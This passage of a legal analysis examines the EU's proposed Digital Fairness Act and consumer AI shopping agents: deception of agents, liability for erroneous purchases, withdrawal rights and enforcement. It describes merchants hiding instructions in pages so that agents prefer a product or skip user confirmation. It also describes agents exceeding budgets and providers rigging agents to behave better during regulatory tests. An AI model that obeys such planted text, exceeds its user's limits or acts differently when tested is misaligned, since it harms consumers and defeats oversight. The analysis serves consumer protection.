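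Part III of Annex I would list ten deceptive designs as unfair in all circumstances, so an authority would not have to show that they affected anyone. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that they include false claims that a product is almost sold out. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) also mentions fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions. The Next Web, a technology news site, adds pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups.

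The existing ban on misleading actions would continue as well. Under the UCPD, a practice is misleading if it contains false information about matters such as price, availability or the product's characteristics, or if it otherwise deceives or is likely to deceive the average consumer about them. The practice must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made.

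The trader's intentions do not matter. In *UPC* (2015), a cable company told one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The EU's Court of Justice held that one piece of false information, given to one consumer by mistake, can be a misleading practice. A shop whose data feed contains an old price therefore cannot defend itself by showing that it forgot to update the feed.

### Whether misleading an agent misleads a consumer

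All these rules refer to consumers, defined as human beings. The average consumer is someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair such a person's decisions, but it was still describing a person. If a merchant deceives only software, an authority would have to show that the rules protect the consumer the software was buying for.

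There is a serious argument that a ban on manipulating consumers would not cover manipulating their agents. A consumer who tells an agent to buy a washing machine and then goes to bed has made their only decision before the merchant does anything, so the merchant can influence only the agent's choice. Courts might also hesitate to extend a ban beyond its wording when a breach could lead to large fines. According to CERRE's summary, Christoph Busch's July 2026 paper argues that existing EU law protects consumers from dark patterns but gives no equivalent protection to agents that act for them.

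Criminal law had the same problem decades ago. Under German law, fraud requires deceiving a person, so the offence did not cover cases in which only a computer received the false data. In 1986 the legislature added a separate offence of computer fraud. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to respond without human intervention. Both legislatures addressed the problem by statute rather than relying on courts to treat a computer as a person.

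The argument for protection starts from the contract. A merchant who demands payment for the agent's purchase is treating it as the consumer's decision, so the merchant cannot consistently deny, when accused of deception, that the consumer decided anything. The UCPD also does not require the consumer to read the false information personally. For example, a shop that lies to a man buying a machine for his elderly mother may distort her purchase even though it never speaks to her.

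In their article for Legal 500, the William Fry lawyers read the proposal as treating the agent as acting for the consumer. That reading supports protecting consumers when a merchant deceives their agent, as does the recital that using an agent waives no rights. But the recital only preserves rights consumers already have, so it would not make deceiving software a misleading practice if the law did not already treat it as one. The lawyers mention no recital about deceived agents.

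An older judgment provides better support. In *Belgian Electronic Sorting Technology* (2013), a company had put a competitor's names into its website's metatags, which are keywords in a page's code that search engines read and visitors do not see. The Court of Justice held that this was advertising, even though the immediate recipient was a search engine, because the metatags could indirectly influence what consumers did. However, the case concerned a different directive, on misleading and comparative advertising, and people still chose for themselves among the search results.

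The UCPD offers another route for practices directed at a particular group of consumers, which are judged by their effect on the group's average member. An authority could define the group as people who shop through agents. Its average member relies on the agent to read the offer, so false data sent to the agent would be likely to affect what that person buys.

Together, these arguments favor interpreting the rules as protecting a user whose agent is misled or manipulated, particularly if the merchant aims the practice at agents. This is still an inference, and it is most doubtful when the agent buys without asking the user. If the agent passes a false price to the user and the user approves the purchase, the merchant has misled a person and the ordinary rules apply.

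Even if the law treated the agent's purchase as the consumer's, it would still have to decide how careful an agent should be. The average consumer is a legal standard that changes slowly, but there is no comparable average agent. A page layout that has no effect on one model may strongly influence another, and a software update could suddenly make the same layout harmful. Authorities can fairly expect a merchant to send accurate data and leave out secret instructions, but not to test its pages against every agent every week. They would therefore do better to focus on what the merchant did than on how easily it influenced a particular agent.

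The separate test for vulnerable consumers is a poor solution. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 5(3) would extend it to any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Someone who uses an agent for a routine purchase has chosen not to exercise their judgment, but it is not impaired. Some members of the European Parliament doubt the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) quotes the Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose as saying that most people can be deceived online. If Parliament reconsidered the distinction, it could deal with agents at the same time.

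One sentence in the regulation would be enough to establish that deceiving or manipulating software acting for a consumer counts as deceiving or manipulating the consumer. The British wording on false representations shows that such a provision can be short.

### A false price, fake scarcity and hidden text

The interpretation matters more in some cases than in others. In the following examples, the agent has a budget of €500 for a washing machine and buys one without asking.

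A shop's data feed lists a machine for €460 including delivery, but the checkout charges €490. A competitor sells the same machine for €475. The agent chooses the shop because of the listed price, sees that €490 is still within the budget and places the order. The consumer pays €15 more than the competitor charges.

If the agent's purchase counts as the consumer's decision, the false price is clearly a misleading action, because it caused a purchase that would not otherwise have happened. On the narrower interpretation, the claim could fail only because the average consumer must make a decision as a result of the practice. It would not fail because no person read the price, since a practice that contains false information need not also deceive anyone. The merchant would have to argue that nobody decided to buy the machine while still demanding €490 for it. The merchant could still be liable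 even if the checkout showed the correct total. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a transactional decision includes the decision to enter a shop, so the breach may be complete before checkout.

The scarcity notice is legally easier to deal with, though it may be the least effective trick. A shop displays "only 2 left" when it has 400 machines in its warehouse. Ströbele Romero reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, used almost the same example to explain what the DFA would ban. People can usually see the notice too, so the shop breaks the rule whether or not an agent visits, and an authority does not need to know how the agent reacted.

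Without a blacklist, a case about the agent alone could fail for lack of evidence. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, scarcity notices did not make any of the three models more likely to choose a product, and they made one model less likely to do so. The shop could therefore argue that its lie had made a sale less likely. The blacklist removes that defence unless the shop sends the notice only to agents. In that case, the shop might argue that the entry bans designs that deceive consumers, and that no consumer could have seen this one.

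The two interpretations differ most on hidden text, which a shop adds to its page so that an agent will read it but people cannot see it. The text might falsely claim, for example, that the machine won a consumer test. This resembles the false price, and the UCPD's existing blacklist also bans false claims that a public or private body has endorsed a product. The text might instead be an instruction to prefer the shop's machine. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the ban on misleading actions fits it badly. Article 10(1) fits better because it covers manipulation as well as deception.

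If the law protected only people who see the manipulation, a shop would break the rules by displaying a misleading sentence but could avoid liability by hiding it. This is a strong reason to reject the narrower interpretation. The judgment on metatags also supports rejecting it, since the text in that case was equally invisible.

Article 29, the ban on undermining compliance that Sibony and colleagues describe, might make the debate unnecessary in some cases. A merchant might use hidden text to tell an agent that its user has already approved the purchase, so that the agent skips a confirmation the provider must obtain. The merchant would then have undermined the provider's compliance, even if it deceived only software. This argument works only if Article 29 covers interference with another trader's duties. An authority could not use the argument against hidden text that merely praises the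 product, because such text does not interfere with any duty under Article 26.

The Commission could also add hidden instructions to the blacklist by delegated act. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for Parliament and the Council, and that extending automatic bans by delegated act will raise the question of which elements are essential. Adding another deceptive design looks permissible, but extending people's protection to the software that acts for them might not be, which is another reason to put the ban on hidden instructions in the regulation itself.

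None of these rules would cover everyone who manipulates an agent. A prankster who hides an instruction in a customer review is not a trader. The shop is not responsible merely because the review appears on its page, although it would be if it had commissioned the text. Who pays for the resulting purchase is a separate question from whether anyone broke the rules on unfair practices.

### Writing offers for agents

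Most of what merchants do to attract agents will be harmless. If a shop adds a washing machine's exact width to its data feed, agents can tell more reliably whether the machine fits a 60-centimetre gap. Marketing firms already offer "generative engine optimisation", which adapts websites to AI systems as search engine optimisation adapts them to Google. In a study of that name, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) found that changes such as adding statistics and quotations could make a page up to 40% more visible in AI-generated answers. If the statistics are true and relevant, readers benefit too.

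The UCPD's recitals accept ordinary advertising that affects how people see a product, provided it does not impair their ability to make an informed decision. Applied to agents, this standard would allow a seller to describe a quiet machine as ideal for a small flat, even if the seller chose those words because a language model responds well to them.

Shops often have good reasons to include text that people cannot see. They write image descriptions for blind customers whose software reads them aloud, and they label prices in their code so that search engines can identify them. Whether hidden content agrees with what people can see is therefore a better test than whether it is hidden. Google similarly asks website owners not to label content that visitors cannot find on the page. A code label of €460 that matches the visible price helps everyone, but a hidden claim that the machine is "the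 only safe choice" serves only to influence software without its user noticing.

The test works less well for descriptions that are accurate, visible and tuned to a model's weaknesses. The rewritten mousepad description was supposed to contain no invented features, yet it raised the product's share of purchases by more than 20 percentage points. It may have added useful information that the old description left out, in which case the agent made a better choice, or it may have used words that the model overvalued. The sales figures cannot show which explanation is right. An authority could test the second by rewriting all eight descriptions in the same style and checking whether the agent still preferred the product.

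Placement raises a similar difficulty. A marketplace that knows an agent prefers the first column could put its most profitable machine there without saying anything false. German case law on human customers suggests that a court might tolerate this. The German law firm Heuking (2026) describes a February 2025 judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg on how a website sold ticket insurance during the order process. The court found an infringement because the site combined slanted wording, repeated prompts and a misleadingly labelled button for refusing. Highlighting the insurance in colour was not enough by itself.

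Colour may influence a person only mildly, but a product's position made one model choose it five times as often. A court that considered only the design would probably treat placement as leniently as colour, but one that considered the effect might find that placement materially distorted the purchase, which Article 10(1) would also prohibit. However, the marketplace has to put some product in the first column, and that product will gain an advantage whatever the marketplace's motive. Evidence that the marketplace changed the order when it detected a particular agent would be more damaging than the order itself. If it gave human visitors and agents the same ranking, a breach would be difficult to establish, even if the agents' users regularly ended up with a worse product.

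## Who bears the loss when the agent buys the wrong thing

A consumer tells an agent to buy a washing machine for at most €500, and the agent orders one for €620. The consumer's loss depends on whether the contract binds them, whether they can undo it, and who must compensate them for any remaining loss. Different laws govern these points.

Busch found in a July 2026 paper for CERRE that EU consumer law gives little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent provider and the merchant should share the risk. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series the paper belongs to, and companies like these have an interest in how legislators divide the risk. But the consumer organisation BEUC sees a similar gap, and mentioned unexpected actions by AI systems when it asked for clearer rules on AI contracting.

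### Whether the contract binds the consumer

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot be the buyer or owe anyone money. The law has to attribute the agent's order to someone, most obviously the consumer who told it to buy.

If courts applied the law on human agents, an order would bind the consumer as long as the software followed its instructions. A human agent who exceeds their instructions usually does not bind the person they act for, unless that person gave the merchant reason to believe the agent had authority. The merchant can then often claim compensation from the agent, but software has no money to pay it. If courts instead treated the software as a tool, like a telephone or an order form, every order would count as the consumer's own. Merchants could rely on the orders they received, but a consumer might have to pay for 40 washing machines ordered because of a bug.

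The DFA does not appear to choose between these approaches. According to Legal 500, it rests on the premise that an agent following instructions acts for the consumer, but this gives little guidance on an agent that ignores them. The recital that consumers keep their rights does not settle whether there is a contract. The definition of an automated system mentions "legal effects for its user", which presupposes that the agent's contracts can bind the consumer but does not make them binding.

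The UCPD leaves the validity, formation and effect of contracts to other law, and the European Commission writes that the proposal's rules on fairness in contracts cover only problems that qualify as commercial practices. National contract law would therefore probably still govern to whom an agent's purchase is attributed.

National courts would probably hold the consumer to the €620 order. In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on an online flight booking in which the customer had typed "not yet known" as the second passenger's name. It held that the booking's meaning depended on how a human recipient would have understood it, not on how the airline's software processed it. A person at the shop would see an ordinary order at the listed price and have no reason to suspect a €500 limit.

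In cross-border sales, it can also be unclear which country's law applies. Under the EU's rules on which law governs a contract, French law usually protects a French buyer if the merchant targets consumers in France. But those rules do not cover whether an agent can bind the person it acts for. If a court treated the software as an agent in the legal sense, a buyer in Lyon and a shop in Kraków could disagree about which country's law decides whether they have a contract.

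### The European Law Institute and UNCITRAL rules

Two sets of non-binding model rules directly address attribution. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 for states to enact if they wish. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation that proposes legal reforms, adopted rules for consumer contracts on 15 April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025).

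Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the UNCITRAL law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A shop that receives an order for 40 washing machines for one flat should suspect an error, so it could not insist on payment. An order for one machine at €620 binds the buyer because it gives the shop no reason for suspicion.

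The European Law Institute first addressed the subject in its more general *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022), which attribute an automated decision to the "operator". They also make the operator responsible for ensuring the system's design complies with the law. That duty suits a company running its own software better than a consumer using someone else's.

The 2025 rules, which are written for consumers, attribute a digital assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it, but Article 22 limits this when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The buyer with the €500 limit seems better off under this rule than under UNCITRAL's, because nobody expects an assistant to ignore an explicit limit. But the merchant could lose a sale even though it did nothing wrong and could not have noticed the error.

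The European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* reports that Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders. Tang also suggested that some of the liability provisions might overburden suppliers of assistants and discourage innovation. The Institute calls an assistant a tool, but Tang doubted that its approach differed from agency law. This doubt seems justified, because a rule under which the user is not bound when the software does something unexpected resembles the limits on a human agent's authority more than the law on tools such as telephones.

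The merchant might be able to recover its loss from the provider. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also cover suppliers' liability to third parties. If those third parties include a merchant whose contract fails because of the assistant, the company that could have prevented the error would bear the loss.

Standard contract terms could settle some of this without legislation. Busch's paper for CERRE reports that a Commission expert group is working on model terms for AI contracting that will draw on the UNCITRAL law. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Model terms work best when the parties have agreed to them in advance,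 as a merchant and a provider might when they connect their systems. But a browser agent may visit a shop that has never dealt with the agent's provider or user.

The loss is easier to attribute when the agent belongs to the retailer. Suppose a customer tells a retailer's assistant to spend at most €500, and it places an order for €620. The retailer would struggle to argue that it reasonably understood the customer to be offering €620, because its own systems had received the limit.

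### Whether the consumer can withdraw

Even if the contract binds the consumer, they can usually end it by using the right of withdrawal. This right is the best protection against an honest error, because the consumer does not have to prove what the agent did.

In this example, the €620 includes €25 for standard delivery, and returning the machine costs €60. If the consumer withdraws in time, the merchant must refund the full €620, but the consumer normally pays the €60 for the return. The merchant also loses whatever it spent on delivering the machine. If agents make many mistakes, the right of withdrawal will therefore shift part of the cost from their providers to merchants.

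The consumer may try the washing machine only as far as they could in a shop. If they use it for three weeks' laundry before returning it, they must pay for the loss in value, unless the merchant failed to explain the right of withdrawal. If the agent chose express delivery, the merchant does not have to refund the extra charge.

The exceptions matter more for agents than for careful human buyers, because some of the purchases that are easiest to get wrong cannot be returned:

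- Hotel rooms, car rental, restaurant bookings and event tickets for a specific date carry no right of withdrawal. In a 2022 case about the ticket seller CTS Eventim, the EU's Court of Justice held that this can apply even when the customer buys through an intermediary.
- Flights and train journeys are largely outside the CRD, so an agent that books the wrong Friday leaves its user dependent on the fare conditions.
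- Consumers cannot withdraw from purchases of goods that spoil quickly, such as fresh fish.
- The same applies to goods made to the buyer's specifications. In *Möbel Kraft* (2020), the Court of Justice held that a customer could not withdraw from an order for a fitted kitchen even though the seller had not started making it.

Busch's paper gives flight booking as an example of what agents will do, so one of their most obvious uses falls into this gap. A sensible provider would require confirmation for purchases that the consumer cannot return, regardless of price, since a €90 non-refundable hotel room is a riskier purchase for an agent than a €400 washing machine from a reliable shop.

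Digital content raises a similar problem to the order button. A consumer who buys a film download loses the right to withdraw once the download starts, but only if they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged losing the right. If an agent ticks the box confirming this, it is unclear whether the consumer has acknowledged anything. A court that required a human acknowledgement would let the consumer withdraw from the purchase.

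Consumers have no right of withdrawal when they buy from a private seller. An agent that searches second-hand marketplaces for the cheapest machine may therefore save its user €50 but give up the user's right to send the machine back, and a price comparison would not show that loss.

### When the law of mistake helps

National law often allows someone to cancel a contract they made by mistake. The conditions vary between countries and are stricter than those for the right of withdrawal, so this is most useful for purchases that carry no such right.

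German law distinguishes errors in expressing a decision from errors in reaching it. A person who means to order one machine but types 11 can cancel, while a person who buys a machine because they wrongly expect prices to rise usually cannot. An agent's error could be of either kind. If the consumer gave a clear instruction and the agent garbled it, the agent resembles a messenger who delivers the wrong message, which German law treats like an error of expression. If the agent was free to choose and chose badly, the error looks more like one in reaching the decision.

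A 2005 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice supports the first comparison. A seller had priced a laptop at €2,650, but a fault in the transfer between two systems changed the price to €245 on the website. The court let the seller cancel the sale. A consumer could argue that an agent turned a €500 limit into a €620 order in much the same way. However, under German law, someone who cancels a contract for mistake must act promptly after discovering the error and compensate the other side for losses from relying on the contract. A hotel, for example, could claim the income it lost by turning away other guests.

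Other legal systems give more weight to whether the other party knew of the mistake, a test that is hard to apply when two programs make the contract. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the profiting software had known, found no knowledge of a mistake, and let the trades stand. The decision does not bind European courts, but it suggests that a consumer would have little chance under such a test if the merchant's software had processed an ordinary-looking order.

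### Claims against the agent's provider

The consumer has a more direct claim under the contract with the provider. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 requires digital services to match their description and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. It covers agents that consumers pay for and many that they receive in exchange for personal data. If an appliance needs its built-in software to work, the parallel directive on the sale of goods usually applies to that software instead.

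An agent that exceeds an explicit price limit almost always fails this standard. An agent that chooses the third-best of 12 suitable machines probably does not, unless the provider advertised that it always finds the best deal, because public statements affect what a consumer may expect. Misread instructions fall between these two cases. If someone asks for a machine that "fits a 60-centimetre gap" and the agent buys one that is 60 centimetres deep but 69 wide, the instruction was clear enough, whereas a request for "a quiet one" is more open to dispute.

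A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the provider. The directive allows a service to fall short of normal expectations only if the provider specifically told the consumer about the shortfall and the consumer separately and expressly accepted it.

The directive's remedies are poorly suited to this loss. The consumer can require the provider to fix the service or reduce its price and, in more serious cases, can end the contract. If the agent costs €20 a month, a price reduction may amount to a few euros, while returning the machine costs €60. A user who provides data instead of money gets no price reduction. Compensation for the €60 depends on national law, which may require the provider to be at fault and may let it limit its liability by contract, though the Unfair Contract Terms Directive restricts clauses that do this in consumer contracts.

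The DFA would add another basis for a claim. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 5(4)(c) would connect breaches of the digital fairness chapter to the general clause and its remedies. Under the UCPD, as amended in 2019, these remedies include compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the end of the contract. If a provider let its agent buy without a confirmation that Article 26 required, the consumer could claim compensation from the provider. The contract to end would most naturally be the one for the agent, because cancelling the washing machine sale would be harsh on a merchant who neither committed the breach nor knew about it.

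Exceeding a limit might not always breach Article 26. An agent that skips a required confirmation clearly breaks the rule. A fully autonomous agent that ignores the €500 budget violates an instruction but not a confirmation setting. Its provider would have supplied the budget-setting tool that the article requires, but a tool that does not work can hardly satisfy that requirement. A provider whose software failed once in 100,000 purchases would reply that its tool works and that Article 26 does not require perfection.

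PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which expects courts to consider agency law, product liability, negligence and contracts. The firm points out that contracts between AI vendors and the businesses that use their software do not bind consumers. A European shopper could likewise hold the agent provider responsible without working out whether the fault lay in a language model the provider had rented.

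Since 1 January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That argument would also achieve little under the Digital Content Directive, because the directive's remedies do not depend on the provider being at fault.

### Claims against the merchant

A merchant that described its washing machine truthfully and delivered what the agent ordered owes no compensation for the agent's error. If the merchant used an unfair practice, the consumer can seek the UCPD remedies, which the proposal would keep. These remedies may not be available if the merchant deceived only the agent, because it is unresolved whether that counts as deceiving a consumer. National law currently sets many of the conditions for these remedies, such as time limits and proof of loss, and these might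 still differ between member states if the directive became a regulation.

Sales law may protect a consumer whose agent relied on a false product description. Under the 2019 directive on the sale of goods, a product must match the description in the contract. If a shop's data feed gives an appliance the best energy rating, A, but the appliance is rated D, the shop has probably failed to deliver what it sold, whether a person or a program read the feed. The consumer could demand repair or replacement for at least two years after delivery. Since a repair cannot turn a D into an A, the consumer would realistically get a different appliance, a lower price or a refund. Sales law does not help with a lie about something other than the product, such as "only 2 left".

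### Why product liability does not cover a bad purchase

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. However, it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. A consumer whose faulty shopping agent simply buys the wrong thing therefore cannot use the Directive to recover the money spent.

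A consumer whose agent pays €120 too much has lost only money, and according to the recitals of the EU's Product Liability Directive, such "pure economic loss" does not by itself create liability. The directive would therefore not compensate a user whose defective agent bought the wrong washing machine, although the developer might have to pay for recovering family photographs if the same defect made the agent delete them.

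In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove fault in claims outside contract law. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

Shoppers lost little when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would not have covered claims under their contract with the agent's provider. Its right to obtain evidence applied only to systems classed as high-risk under the AI Act, which ordinary shopping agents are not. For other systems, a court could have presumed that a developer's fault caused the harm only if the claimant would have found this excessively difficult to prove. That presumption might have helped merchants, who have no contract with the provider and must rely on non-contractual claims under national law.

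### Getting the money back from the bank

Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. A customer may have to bear up to €50 if someone misused their card, and the entire loss if the customer was grossly negligent.

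A payment is authorised if the consumer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If an agent spends €620 despite a €500 limit, whether the payment was authorised may depend on where the limit was recorded. If the consumer signed a payment mandate with that limit and the bank could check it, the payment exceeded what the consumer had consented to. If the limit existed only in a chat with the agent, the bank saw a valid card payment and would probably refuse a refund. A consumer who gave the agent their banking password would have an even weaker case, because consumers must keep their security details safe.

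Another part of the directive may fit agents better. If a payment goes through the merchant, as card payments do, the customer can ask for a refund of an authorised payment within eight weeks, provided the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the amount exceeded what the customer could reasonably have expected. Legislators had cases such as hotel and car rental bills in mind. A consumer could argue that they authorised a purchase "up to €500" and could not have expected €620. The bank would reply that the agent specified the exact amount at checkout, so the answer again depends on whether the agent's act counts as the consumer's.

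Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement in November 2025 to replace the EU's 2015 payment rules, but the old rules still apply in late 2026 because the agreement gives banks a long transition period. The new rules would extend refunds to customers tricked by someone impersonating their bank. That extension would not cover a customer whose agent bought the wrong washing machine because a shop misled it. Busch's CERRE paper identifies authorisation and customer authentication as unresolved problems for agents.

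A bank refund also does not cancel the sale. If the contract binds the consumer, the merchant can still demand its €620.

### Four purchases that went wrong

In each of the following cases, the consumer asks for a washing machine 60 centimetres wide for at most €500 and lets the agent buy one without further approval. The agent comes from an independent provider, and returning the machine would cost €60. The answers assume that the DFA has become law as proposed.

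| What goes wrong | Does the contract bind the consumer? | Can they undo it? | Who should pay for the remaining loss? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays €620 | Probably, because the merchant cannot see the limit | Yes, by withdrawing within 14 days | The provider | High for withdrawal; moderate for the claim |
| The agent misreads the width and buys a machine 69 centimetres wide | Probably | Yes, by withdrawing | The provider, if the instruction was clear | High for withdrawal; moderate to low for the claim |
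| A shop's data feed claims an A rating for a D-rated machine | Yes, unless the consumer ends it | Yes, by withdrawing or under sales law | The merchant | High under sales law; moderate under the rules on unfair practices |
| The agent buys a €480 machine from an undisclosed sponsor, though another shop sells it for €440 | Probably | Yes, by withdrawing | The provider, for breaking the sponsor rule | High for the breach; moderate for the amount |

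If the agent had bought a concert ticket or a flight, the consumer could not withdraw from the purchase. In the first two cases, the consumer could then recover the loss only through the less certain claim against the provider.

The parties may also dispute the amount of the loss. In the first case, the consumer may want to keep the machine and claim €120 from the provider. The provider could answer that the consumer has not lost €120, because the machine is worth €620, and could have returned it at a cost of €60. National courts generally expect people to take reasonable steps to limit their losses, so a consumer who returns the machine and claims the €60 has a simpler case than one who keeps it.

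In the fourth case, the consumer can show that the identical machine was available for €440, so the loss is €40. If the sponsored machine were a different model, a court would have to decide what the agent would have bought without the sponsorship. The provider might show that the consumer would have approved the purchase anyway, in which case the breach caused no loss.

### Proof and the case for a liability rule

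A consumer who makes a claim must show what they told the agent and what it did. The provider holds most of this evidence, including the record of which offers the agent considered. Repeating the request proves little, because the agent's language model may produce a different result and the provider may have updated it since.

Existing law offers some help. If a defect becomes apparent while the provider is supplying the agent, the Digital Content Directive requires the provider to prove that the service worked properly. The consumer must still prove a financial loss to claim compensation under national law. The EU's data protection law also entitles consumers to a copy of their personal data, usually within a month and free of charge. The copy should include their instructions and orders, but it might not include a list of machines that the agent rejected. Few people would go to this trouble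 over €40, and those whose agent conceals a sponsor may never learn that they have a claim.

Busch's July paper listed the validity and enforceability of contracts made through agents among the most urgent gaps and called for clearer rules on liability. Articles 26 and 27, as Legal 500 describes them, contain no general rule on whether such contracts are valid or on who pays for an agent's errors.

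The argument for adding a liability rule is that the provider can do most to prevent errors, by testing the software and blocking payments above the limit, and can spread the cost of rare failures across all its customers. The consumer can do none of this, and the merchant usually cannot see the consumer's instruction to the agent. CERRE warns that, without clear liability rules, consumers have little reason to trust agents and providers have little incentive to offer them.

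There are reasonable objections to making providers pay for every disappointing purchase. Providers would charge more or make their agents check with the consumer so often that delegation became pointless. Consumers might also give vague instructions and blame the agent for the result. A broad rule would fit awkwardly into a law about commercial practices, since an unintended software error is not a practice in the ordinary sense. Parliament and the Council would also have to agree on matters that member states have long kept in their own contract law.

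A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The provider could be liable when its agent exceeds a limit the consumer set, such as a maximum price or a ban on subscriptions, unless the provider proves that the consumer changed the limit or caused the error. The provider would also have to keep a record of the limits and give the consumer a copy on request. A dispute would require deciding only whether the agent had stayed within its limits, not whether it had chosen well. Consumers would still bear the risk of vague instructions, which would give them a reason to write clear ones.

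Busch's CERRE paper also suggests "circuit-breakers" that would require a new confirmation above a certain value or for certain products, even when the agent has permission to buy alone. Requiring confirmation for non-refundable travel and made-to-measure goods would prevent losses that the right of withdrawal cannot undo. Circuit-breakers would do little about an €8 subscription that the consumer does not notice for a year, so the two measures would work best together.

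## Enforcement, overlap with other EU law and the timetable

Few consumers will sue over €40, so Article 26 would depend largely on public enforcement. Article 5(4)(c) would make this easier by treating any breach of Article 26 as unfair in itself. An authority would not need to prove either element of the UCPD's general clause, namely that the trader fell short of professional diligence and that its conduct was likely to distort the average consumer's decisions.

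Suppose an agent buys running shoes for €95 without asking the consumer first, from a shop that pays the agent's provider a commission. The authority would need to prove that the provider offered the agent to consumers, that it received a payment for proposing the purchase, and that the consumer never confirmed the purchase.

### National authorities and the Commission

National authorities would handle most cases, and their powers differ. Italy's competition authority can fine a company up to €10 million for an unfair practice. Germany relies mainly on lawsuits by competitors and consumer associations, and its authorities can impose fines for unfair practices only in coordinated European cases. A regulation would give both countries the same rules, but one might still enforce them more actively than the other.

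When a practice affects several countries, their authorities can already investigate it together. The Commission helps coordinate such cases but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). Article 30(4) would let the Commission investigate and act against "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". The current cooperation regulation uses this term for infringements that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states (18 of 27) that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population.

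If the new regulation keeps this threshold, agent providers could reach it easily. An agent usually runs the same software everywhere, so one faulty confirmation setting could affect users in every member state on the same day. Large American providers would be obvious candidates for a Commission case. Companies from outside the EU would also have to appoint a representative there, giving authorities someone to send questions and decisions to.

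The Commission's role also depends on the accompanying regulation, COM(2026) 1120, which would give it its investigative powers. If Parliament and the Council adopted only the DFA, national authorities could enforce Article 26, but the Commission would presumably remain a coordinator.

### How large the fines could be

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 35 sets different limits on fines from the Commission and from national authorities. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are unavailable. Member states could set higher maximums.

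- **Commission case.** A provider with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion lets its agent make sponsored purchases throughout the EU without asking. The Commission could fine it up to €600 million.
- **Coordinated national case.** A retailer's assistant ignores confirmation settings in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands, where the retailer has a combined turnover of €500 million. The maximum fine would have to be at least €20 million. The retailer's sales in Spain would not count.
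- **Unknown turnover.** A provider in a similar national case has no public accounts and does not disclose its sales. The maximum would have to be at least €2 million.

These limits might not deter every provider. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €50 million, all of it in the countries concerned, earns €4.75 million by concealing a €4.75 commission on each of a million purchases. A 4% fine would be €2 million and a 6% fine €3 million, so the provider could still profit unless national law allowed a higher fine or let the authority confiscate the gains.

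Turnover is also a poor measure of a young company's influence. A start-up with a million users and €50 million from investors might have a turnover of only €500,000, in which case the Commission could fine it no more than €30,000. Such a company would probably worry more about an order to stop the practice than about the fine.

### How an authority could test an agent

The current cooperation regulation allows national authorities to make test purchases under a false identity. An authority could open an account with an agent provider, choose to confirm contracts above €100, and tell the agent to buy three products costing €95, €130, and €98 plus €6 for delivery. The test would show whether the agent asks for confirmation when it should, what it tells the user first, and whether it counts delivery towards the limit.

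The authority could avoid buying real goods by running its own test shop, as Allouah and colleagues did in their experiments. It could also sign the shop up for the provider's commission programme, so that there is a payment the agent has to disclose.

One successful purchase proves little, because the agent may behave differently the next time. If an agent skips a required confirmation with probability p, and each purchase is independent of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n purchases is

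1 − (1 − p)^n

If the agent fails in 1% of purchases, the authority has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 purchases. It would need about 300 purchases for a 95% chance. If the agent fails once in 1,000 purchases, the authority would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance, which is realistic in an automated test shop but not when buying real washing machines.

A provider could also program its agent to behave better during tests, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test. Authorities should therefore make some purchases from ordinary shops, through accounts that look like any other customer's.

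### The records an authority would need

Tests reveal how an agent behaves now, but an authority that receives a complaint about a purchase in March needs to know what happened in March. Useful records would include:

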